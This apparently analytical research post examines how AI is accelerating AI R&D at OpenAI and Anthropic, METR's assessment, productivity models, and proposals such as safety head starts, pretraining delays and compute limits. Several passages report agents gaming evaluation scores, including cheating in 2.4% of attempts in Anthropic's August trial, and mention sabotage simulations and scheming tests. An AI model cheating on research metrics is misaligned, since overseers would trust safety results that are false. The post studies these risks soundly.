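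Token counts are a poor measure of how much human work AI has replaced. Suppose an agent needs 200 tokens to recommend one of three experiments and 20,000 to write the code for it. Even if AI did all the planning and coding, planning would make up only about 1% of the tokens. Planning's small share of tokens is therefore little evidence that it is among the least automated tasks. It probably is among them, though, since OpenAI states separately that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

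Growth in token use is also hard to interpret. An agent that fails three times before it succeeds uses more tokens than one that succeeds immediately. An agent might also check a training run every minute through the night, which nobody would have paid a person to do. OpenAI's researchers now run more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but they also have much more computing power, so agents may not account for the whole increase.

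### Success with human help

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Between January and July, success rates generally rose across several ranges of task length, but people had to steer the agents more as tasks became more complex. Over the last six months of the data, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person 4–8 hours involved at least one human intervention.

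So agents must have completed fewer than half of these tasks without help, even if they eventually succeeded at all of them. If they succeeded at 70% overall, they completed fewer than 35% without help. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released early in this period, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's benchmark, where agents get no help. Some interventions may have been unnecessary, and the two companies' models differ, but the comparison supports Naam's view that horizons are shorter in real research than on benchmarks.

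An agent that needs ten minutes of correction from a researcher on an eight-hour task still saves nearly the whole day. But the researcher must notice the problem in time, which is easier when an experiment crashes than when the agent misinterprets its result.

The data also leave out every task whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. Fuzzy tasks are more likely to be left out, so OpenAI's success rates mostly describe work that is fairly easy to check. They can't measure how much worse agents do on work that is harder to check.

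### METR's assessment of Anthropic

OpenAI measured what its researchers and agents do, which may not correspond closely to progress. METR tried to measure progress itself in work it did at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, and reported on that work in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

METR received scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic progress and computing power, and data on staff numbers, code and spending on agents. It also conducted about 15 interviews. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's list of this evidence. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

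The main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Based on all its evidence, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

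The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data for this estimate included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher figure to the newer models. The unreleased models also make it harder to argue that capabilities jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise improved at the old rate. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models could make that argument.

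METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Even if the 80% figure is right, AI's effect on the pace of research could be modest or very large, depending on the total acceleration. AI alone would have made progress about 1.24 times as fast if the total is 1.3, 1.8 times as fast if it is 2, and 2.6 times as fast if it is 3.

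Most of this effect comes from AI assisting people, according to the staff METR interviewed. Discussing the report on an 80,000 Hours podcast, Luisa Rodriguez quotes a researcher who credits promising discoveries to people who "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". In this example, people supply the ideas and AI makes them easy to test, which helps most when experiments are short and their results are clear.

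Autonomous work is growing, however. Rodriguez reports that Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research from start to finish early in 2026, but by August it was doing about a quarter that way, with people supervising. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that, in METR's view, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

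METR found no evidence that a shortage of algorithmic improvements, computing power or data would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. A company can also double its pace without noticing a bottleneck that will matter later. For example, if waiting for experiments took up 30% of the original research time and AI couldn't shorten it, Amdahl's law would limit the total speedup to 3.3 times. The company could still double its pace by doing everything else 3.5 times as fast.

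### Doubts about the doubling

Rodriguez describes an objection from Toby Ord, the philosopher who proposed the half-life model of agents' success. Ord argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and that large runs usually produce a one-off jump in ability. If we allow for such a jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

METR repeated its analysis with different statistical methods and benchmarks, and with some models left out. Nearly every version still gave a rate about twice as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the index wasn't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic allowed it to publish. This reasonably defends METR's judgement, but it doesn't help outsiders decide whether Ord's explanation fits the data better.

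Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that it had tuned its models less to the benchmarks. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look like an acceleration.

The index's most important limitation for the order of automation is that it covers well-specified tasks. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that a program or a language model can grade such tasks, and that progress on messier ones may not have accelerated as much. If Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast at coding but no faster at judging research, the index might still show almost all of that doubling in speed. It would then overstate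 how soon AI could take over the fuzzy parts of safety research.

The index can also miss real progress. Rodriguez cites METR's observation that AI's mathematics scores haven't accelerated much, even though AI has begun to solve some of the field's most famous problems. METR therefore says its estimate might be too low because the index sometimes lags behind practical results, though it might also be too high because the index focuses on easily verified tasks.

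### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any information that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended on the removed evidence. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to trust its judgement far more than is ideal.

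Full publication would have let outside researchers test their own interpretations of the evidence, as Ord did with the index, though it might not have settled the matter. METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit the evidence together.

McCandlish defended the decision by saying that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is plausible, because a rival that knew which parts of training research benefit most from AI could concentrate on automating those parts. But anyone trying to work out the order of automation within Anthropic would need the same information.

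Anthropic's own public estimates were lower. In August, the company judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). It had become less confident in this estimate because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements. In a second review, METR concluded that Anthropic's August report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

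The difference mattered because Anthropic had planned stronger security and monitoring once AI let it make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez reports that METR analysed Anthropic's private data and got a figure of 1.97. With a confidence interval as wide as the published one, 1.97 could not be distinguished from 2, so it was no evidence that the company was still below its threshold. Anthropic later acknowledged in a filing for its stock market listing that it had crossed the threshold, and McCandlish promised a separate report with the company's own analysis.

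### Staff estimates of their own speedup

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers the polls very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and a speedup in one person's work doesn't mean the company's progress speeds up by the same factor.

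A rough calculation shows how far apart the two can be. Ryan Greenblatt has suggested that the pace of AI R&D might rise with the speed of research labour to the power of 0.55, and with computing power to the power of 0.45. With computing power unchanged, a 12-fold increase in the speed of labour would give

$$12^{0.55} \approx 3.9$$

AI would then have made Anthropic's progress nearly four times as fast, above the top of METR's range. An AI contribution of 1.7, the figure that the AI Futures Project derived from METR's findings, would require labour to be only about 2.6 times as fast. The exponents are uncertain, and the newest model may not yet have had time to affect the index, but employees probably overestimated their gains several times over.

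An earlier Anthropic survey, from March 2026, gave a median productivity gain of 4x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would be indifferent between its current situation and one in which its technical staff had no AI but did all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood Research considers this very unlikely. Employees may have been thinking of the tasks AI helped with most.

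METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about their speed, the value of what they produced, how they divided their time between activities, and what payment they would accept to give up their AI tools. The gain in speed can be much larger than the gain in value. Suppose AI lets someone build a chart viewer in one hour instead of ten, but they would never have spent more than two hours on it. The task went ten times faster, but the hour produced only about two hours' worth of value.

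Even careful questions can't fully solve the problem, because people don't observe how long the same work would have taken without AI. In METR's 2025 trial with open-source programmers, participants thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower on average. Inexperience with the tools explains part of that error, so Anthropic's staff may judge better.

### From merged code to research output

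Records of finished work avoid some of these problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 each contributor merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. It warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

Kwa (2026) tried to work out how much faster research would be if the extra code were as good as the old code. The simplest version of the model assumes that research output *Y* depends on the amount of code *q_c* and the amount of everything else *q_o*, such as thinking and writing:

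$$Y = q_c^{\beta}\,q_o^{1-\beta}$$

Here *β* is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If the amount of code rises by a factor *M* and nothing else changes, uplift is

$$U = M^{\beta}$$

With half of researchers' time spent on coding and eight times as much code, uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

The model assumes that code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. Kwa therefore varied the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one can replace the other. A low σ means that researchers need both in nearly fixed proportions, while a high σ means that more code can largely replace other work. The eightfold rise in code has different explanations in each case:

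| σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent on coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

Uplift hardly changes because the two unknowns, how well code substitutes for other work and how much AI sped up coding, offset each other. If code is a poor substitute, researchers move their time away from coding, so AI must have sped up coding enormously for them to produce eight times as much code. If it is a good substitute, they spend more time on coding, so a smaller speedup would explain the same increase.

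The same data are evidence against the strictest kind of bottleneck, in which every unit of research needs fixed amounts of code and other work. Suppose each took half of a researcher's time. Even if coding then took no time, researchers could only double their other work, so they would need only twice as much code. The eightfold increase in code suggests that they used code in place of something else, unless much of the code was useless.

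That exception is the main weakness of the argument, because AI may use more lines than a person to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, the central estimate was that programmers with AI wrote 1.83 times as much code per task, though the data were too sparse for a firm conclusion. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.83 reduces it to 4.4. In a version of Kwa's model in which AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code, this correction lowers uplift from 2.3–2.7 to 1.8–2.1.

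Researchers may also produce code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. People may also write more code because it has become more fun. One reader of Kwa's post reported testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. If the number of good ideas per month stayed the same, most of the extra code added little.

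Kwa thinks these effects are unlikely to bring uplift below 2. Code per contributor rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, so more verbose code can't easily explain the later growth. The estimates also assume that AI helps only with code. If it made other work 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

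Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, although others at METR disagree. With Greenblatt's exponents, that would make overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is close to the AI contribution derived from METR's later assessment. The agreement is only weak evidence for either figure, because they describe different periods and both come from METR researchers studying the same company.

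The model also suggests that coding agents could help some research areas more than others. If agents increased every team's code output eightfold, a team that had spent 70% of its time on coding would become 4.3 times as productive, while one that had spent 20% would become only 1.5 times as productive. Alignment theorists would gain less than engineers who make training more efficient. Interpretability researchers who spend most of their time programming might gain as much as many capabilities researchers, if they could trust the agents' output.

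### No separate figures for safety research

The published company data can't be used to test this prediction. OpenAI counts every member of its research organization as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Its six categories separate coding from planning, but code for a pretraining experiment and code for a test of honesty fall into the same category. A rise in coding could therefore come from either kind of research.

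Anthropic has more detailed data. It gave METR internal surveys of self-reported uplift by team, along with code counts for some research teams, but the team-level results are not public. Anthropic has published an estimate that safety research took about 6% of its R&D computing power in one week of July, but this doesn't show whether AI helped safety researchers more or less than their colleagues.

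Company-wide averages can't fill this gap, because safety researchers may be too few to affect them much. Suppose they make up a tenth of a research organization whose average uplift is 2.5. If AI doesn't help them at all, everyone else needs to average only 2.67 to keep the overall figure at 2.5. An outsider who saw only that figure couldn't tell this company from one in which AI helped everyone equally.

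The index that METR used can show that models are gaining capabilities twice as fast, but nobody has a comparable measure of how quickly researchers are learning to align them. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also do safety and alignment research, but warns that nobody can assume safety will keep pace with capabilities. OpenAI's usage data don't show whether safety is keeping pace.

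If companies reported agents' use, success and interventions separately for each kind of research, the figures would show which researchers were handing over more work to agents and whether Wehner's ranking of research areas was right. Companies would also need to record how long each team waited for results, because otherwise no one can tell whether capabilities research is slowing down in the way Rohin Shah expects. A safety team that accepted many plausible but mistaken results would appear to be automating its work successfully unless the company also tracked how often later checks overturned them.

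## Proposals to bring safety automation forward

Safety researchers can change the order in which AI speeds up research by making their own work easier to automate, and they often don't need anyone's permission to do so. Companies and governments can change it by holding capabilities research back, or by giving safety researchers stronger models and more computing power first.

### Faster tests and better scores

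Agents have done best on safety problems that researchers could test and score within hours, so one proposal is to create more such problems. Wehner suggests building test models with known faults, experiments that measure how well oversight methods work, and simulated contests between a model that attempts sabotage and the safeguards meant to stop it. In Wehner's scoring model, raising every safety area's feedback score by one point would close almost a quarter of the gap between safety and capabilities research.

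*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* argues that it is no harder than in other fields to judge whether a safety paper is technically correct, or whether a tool is useful under given assumptions about the threat. The unusually hard part is judging whether those assumptions hold and whether the work makes AI safer. If this is right, better tests could help agents with most of a safety project, but not with those last two judgements.

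Bowkis and colleagues propose ways to score some of that judgement too. Specialists could supply questions that they can settle but non-specialists can't. Researchers could also use projects that people finished after an agent's training data ended. The agent would get the notes, code and meeting records from the first part of a project and carry on from there. It might have to decide whether to abandon an approach that the original team later found didn't work. This would test research judgement directly, although a team's records can't show how well an approach it never tried would have worked.

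Agents may also raise a score without making anything safer, as some did in the weak-to-strong experiment. Even rare cheating matters when agents try many ideas. In Anthropic's August trial on ten known failures, 2.4% of attempts involved cheating. If attempts are independent, the chance that a search of 150 of them includes at least one cheat is

$$1 - 0.976^{150} \approx 0.97$$

The search keeps whatever scores highest, so one undetected cheat could displace every honest method.

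An imperfect score is still useful if nobody games it. Suppose methods' scores and their real effects on safety both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.5. The highest-scoring of 150 methods would score about 2.6 standard deviations above average, and its real effect would be about 1.3 standard deviations above average. But the correlation may not hold among the highest scores, where agents are most likely to have found a trick that the test's designers overlooked.

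Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to get worse once agents design the metrics themselves, because a flaw in a metric would affect all later research that optimizes that metric. A partial defence is to score each method on several benchmarks and hide one of them, as in the August trial. This requires benchmarks that don't share the same flaw, which may be hard to write for a fault like scheming.

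### Research pipelines and project specifications

In *We should try to automate AI safety work ASAP* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organization Apollo Research argues that safety researchers should build automated pipelines now, so that they can use each new model as soon as it is available. A developer could then immediately use one system to make the next one safer. Hobbhahn distinguishes automating a process that people have designed from automating research, including coming up with the ideas. In April 2025, he thought models were ready for many tasks of the first kind but was much more sceptical about the second. The weak-to-strong experiment a year later suggests that agents can now supply ideas too, at least for problems with a clear score.

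*Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* quotes an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that shows how much preparation might help. In what Greenblatt calls a quite optimistic case, AI makes research 3 times as fast for one year and 10 times as fast for the next. Those two years would bring 13 years of progress, 11 more than without AI. Greenblatt supposes that safety research might lose half of this benefit, partly because of delays in putting the models to work, and so gain about six extra years. If better preparation cut the loss to a quarter, safety research would gain about eight extra years.

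The same post suggests writing detailed plans for some large engineering projects and leaving agents to carry them out later. If a project would take *L* months now, and future agents will make it *s* times as fast, waiting *w* months for those agents still gets it done sooner as long as

$$w < L\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

If agents would triple the speed of a 12-month project, the longest worthwhile wait for them is 8 months. Waiting makes sense only if the agents arrive on time and nobody needs the result earlier. It suits well-specified software better than an experiment whose outcome would change what researchers try next.

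Some preparation for automating safety research is mundane, such as making the documentation of safety software easier for coding agents to use. Skinkle and colleagues describe trying this in *Automating AI safety: What we can do today*. They point out that shortening the documentation saves space but may remove something an agent needs, and suggest measuring how different cuts affect agents' performance.

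*Building AI Research Fleets* compares research automation to the industrial revolution, which replaced craftsmen with assembly lines instead of mechanical craftsmen. Research groups may likewise have to reorganize their work around what agents do well, rather than simply add a new model to their existing workflow. Hobbhahn accepts that new models will make most of the preparation obsolete. In the weak-to-strong experiment, a fixed workflow even made agents perform worse. Data, scoring systems and access to computing power therefore seem safer investments than detailed instructions for agents.

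Better research tools can also speed up capabilities research. A program that lets agents launch and monitor experiments is useful to anyone who trains models. Hobbhahn thinks developers probably already have such pipelines for capabilities. If so, a safety team that builds its own is mostly catching up. The risk is greater with general tools that outsiders publish than with, say, a collection of models with hidden faults. Wehner acknowledges a significant risk of speeding up capabilities research but expects safety research to benefit much more.

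### Training agents for fuzzy tasks

Agents also need the judgement to decide what an experiment implies about a more capable system, which better benchmarks and pipelines would not give them. Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to train this judgement. One is to teach agents related tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over. The other is to help people check the fuzzy tasks directly.

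Expecting skill to carry over means assuming that doing well on the training task indicates doing well on the real one, and that both the skill and this link persist when the agent is deployed. Bowkis and colleagues worry less about persistence, because developers can keep training an agent on the work it does after deployment. Confirming the link remains an unsolved problem, since it requires someone who can judge the real task.

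Researchers could instead develop a theory of how skills generalize that is good enough to predict when training on a substitute task will work. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing this on finished research. Researchers might train an agent to predict the results of simple experiments, then check whether it had become better at judging a project whose outcome they already know. Using weaker models with older training data would leave more finished projects that the models had never seen. But a rule that holds for weak models on finished projects may not hold for a stronger model on an open question.

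Scalable oversight tries to improve the human judgments used to train agents. Choosing better judges, or having agents point out the decisions that matter most, could improve this training signal somewhat. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this is enough, and look to methods that break a hard question into easier ones, have a person judge those, and combine the answers.

Some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy. To decide whether a new agent is scheming, someone might have to judge the relevance of an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model. Experts may disagree about this, but existing methods assume that one person can give a clear and correct answer. Breaking the question up still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

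Combining the answers is also an unsolved problem. Debate works with deductive arguments, in which the conclusion follows if every step is true. If an argument has ten steps and each has a 0.1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can't exceed 1%, whether or not the errors are related. But test results that rely on the same mistaken theory can all be misleading, as in the earlier example of ten papers. A method for combining test results therefore has to estimate how their errors are related, and Bowkis and colleagues say existing methods don't do this satisfactorily.

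Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents periodically condense a large body of research into a few new results that people can check, which would leave people with fewer connections to work out. Another agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the condensed version, and its accuracy would give a score that training could improve. But if the original research were wrong throughout, the agent could predict its conclusions perfectly from a condensed version that was also wrong. They also propose having one team of agents hide errors in a set of papers while another team helps people find them, which would show what kinds of error get past reviewers.

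Giving agents better judgement might not change the order of automation much, because capabilities researchers also need to choose experiments and interpret ambiguous results. Better judgement would help safety research more where judgement is the main obstacle. The greatest benefit may be that people could trust automated safety research, even if capabilities research sped up just as much.

### Early access and computing power

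A company can change the order of automation more directly by deciding who uses a new model first. Wehner suggested giving safety researchers a month with each new model before anyone uses it to improve capabilities, or reserving a fixed share of computing power for automated safety research.

In November 2026, Anthropic announced an experiment with a shorter version of the first idea. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving future models' capabilities. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that safety and security researchers can use the model during those two weeks once the company has confirmed that it is safe to use internally. If that confirmation took a week, their head start would be one week instead of two.

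A two-week head start is long enough for some safety projects. Import AI (2026) reports that the researchers' and agents' work in the weak-to-strong experiment took 12 days in total, and the searches for ways to repair known failures took only 48 hours. But METR's imagined sabotage study took 42 days, including waits for outside access and review. A project that takes people 6 to 12 months would fit only if AI made it 13 to 26 times as fast. The head start therefore helps most with short projects that are easy to score, which are already the easiest part of safety research to automate.

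The gain also depends on how much better the new model is. In METR's pilot study, people optimizing a training script worked 1.8 times as fast with Claude Fable 5 as with Claude Opus 4.6. If safety researchers sped up as much, they would do as much in two weeks with the new model as in about 25 days with the old one, a gain of 11 days. Successive models often differ less than those two, so the usual gain would probably be smaller.

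Outsiders can't easily tell whether the company keeps to the rule. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as capabilities research and which counts as safety. The line between the two can be unclear. For example, making training tasks harder to cheat on may make a model both more honest and more capable.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, LessWrong, 2026) proposes a rule that would be easier to check. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. The period might start at 10 days and rise to 90, because some problems appear only over long tasks or when many agents work together. This would give testers more time, but it wouldn't give automated safety research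 a head start, because the new model couldn't do other safety work during that period either.

### Slowing capabilities research

Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no safety incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic may extend it if safety and security haven't improved enough by January.

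The delay will probably gain little time. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Smaller-scale research continues while the training run waits, and the run can then use all the algorithmic improvements made in the meantime.

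The delay may do more for safety by freeing staff for other work. Mynavi News reports that in recent months Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and is moving more than 100 others. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Security fixes don't automate alignment research, but moving staff away from capabilities work could affect the order of automation more than a few days' delay.

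A waiting period has a larger effect if a company applies it to every new model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes making such a period a legal requirement for all frontier companies, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Dario Amodei is the head of Anthropic. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest model to estimate the effect on superintelligence. Lifland gives estimates for the two milestones before it:

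| Wait for each new model | Superhuman AI researcher | AI that beats top experts at nearly everything | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | About 2 months later, for 60–90 days | About 3.5–5 months later, for 60–90 days | 126 days later |

These estimates come from the same family of models, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. They also assume that the waits continue throughout the acceleration. For the figure of 60 to 90 days, Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which he calls generous.

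The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026) supposes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that six more generations of Claude follow once AI is improving itself. Even if all capabilities research stopped during each 14-day wait, the waits would add only 84 days in total. Häggström considers 14 days far too short. Lifland sees some value in the wait as practice, but thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown.

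Restricting computing power could slow progress much more. *How slower does takeoff go with 10× less compute* estimates that a company with a tenth of the computing power for AI R&D would go through a rapid acceleration about six times more slowly, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The estimate assumes the company cuts experiments, automated researchers and final training runs in proportion. A limit that covered safety research would slow it too, though probably by less where experiments need little compute. Exempting safety research would change the order of automation more, but someone would again have to decide what counts as safety research.

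*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about growth. In its model, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of time horizons, so a doubling that now takes 3.6 months would take 7.2 months. But this result depends on the assumption that algorithmic progress requires computing power for experiments, which rules out an acceleration driven by AI labour alone, the case in which a slowdown might matter most.

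OpenAI has some direct evidence of how researchers respond to a partial restriction. On August 7, 2026, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, it required researchers to use the model in more secure environments. OpenAI reports that the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the combined allocation, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

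This suggests that a limit on one model mostly moves research to other models. Capabilities research may still have fallen below 98% of its former pace, because researchers may learn less about the newest model from experiments on an older one. The restriction may also have displaced safety work as well as capabilities work, because most Astra-class computing in the preceding weeks went to testing safety and security improvements. The data cover one company for one week, and OpenAI says only that the pattern is consistent with substitution.

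Timing is another difficulty. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that a pause which ends before the most dangerous period may not add any time during that period, and may even shorten it. It favors limits that governments can tighten or relax as they learn more. The timing problem is more serious for a single six-week delay than for a waiting period that applies to each new model.

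Rival countries might also catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would slow down somewhat too. ChinaTalk expects restrictions on computing power or automated research to cost the United States part of its lead but probably not all of it. That would allow the delays of a few months in the table, but not the many years that Lifland wants, which is why he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

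Companies could also use a slowdown to move resources into safety. Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that once automated research passes a risk threshold, governments should encourage companies to shift resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer. OpenAI's data show that computing power withdrawn from one model was soon put to other uses, so a rule might have to specify where the resources go. Safety teams could use the extra computing power quickly only if they already had experiments for agents to run and ways to check the results.
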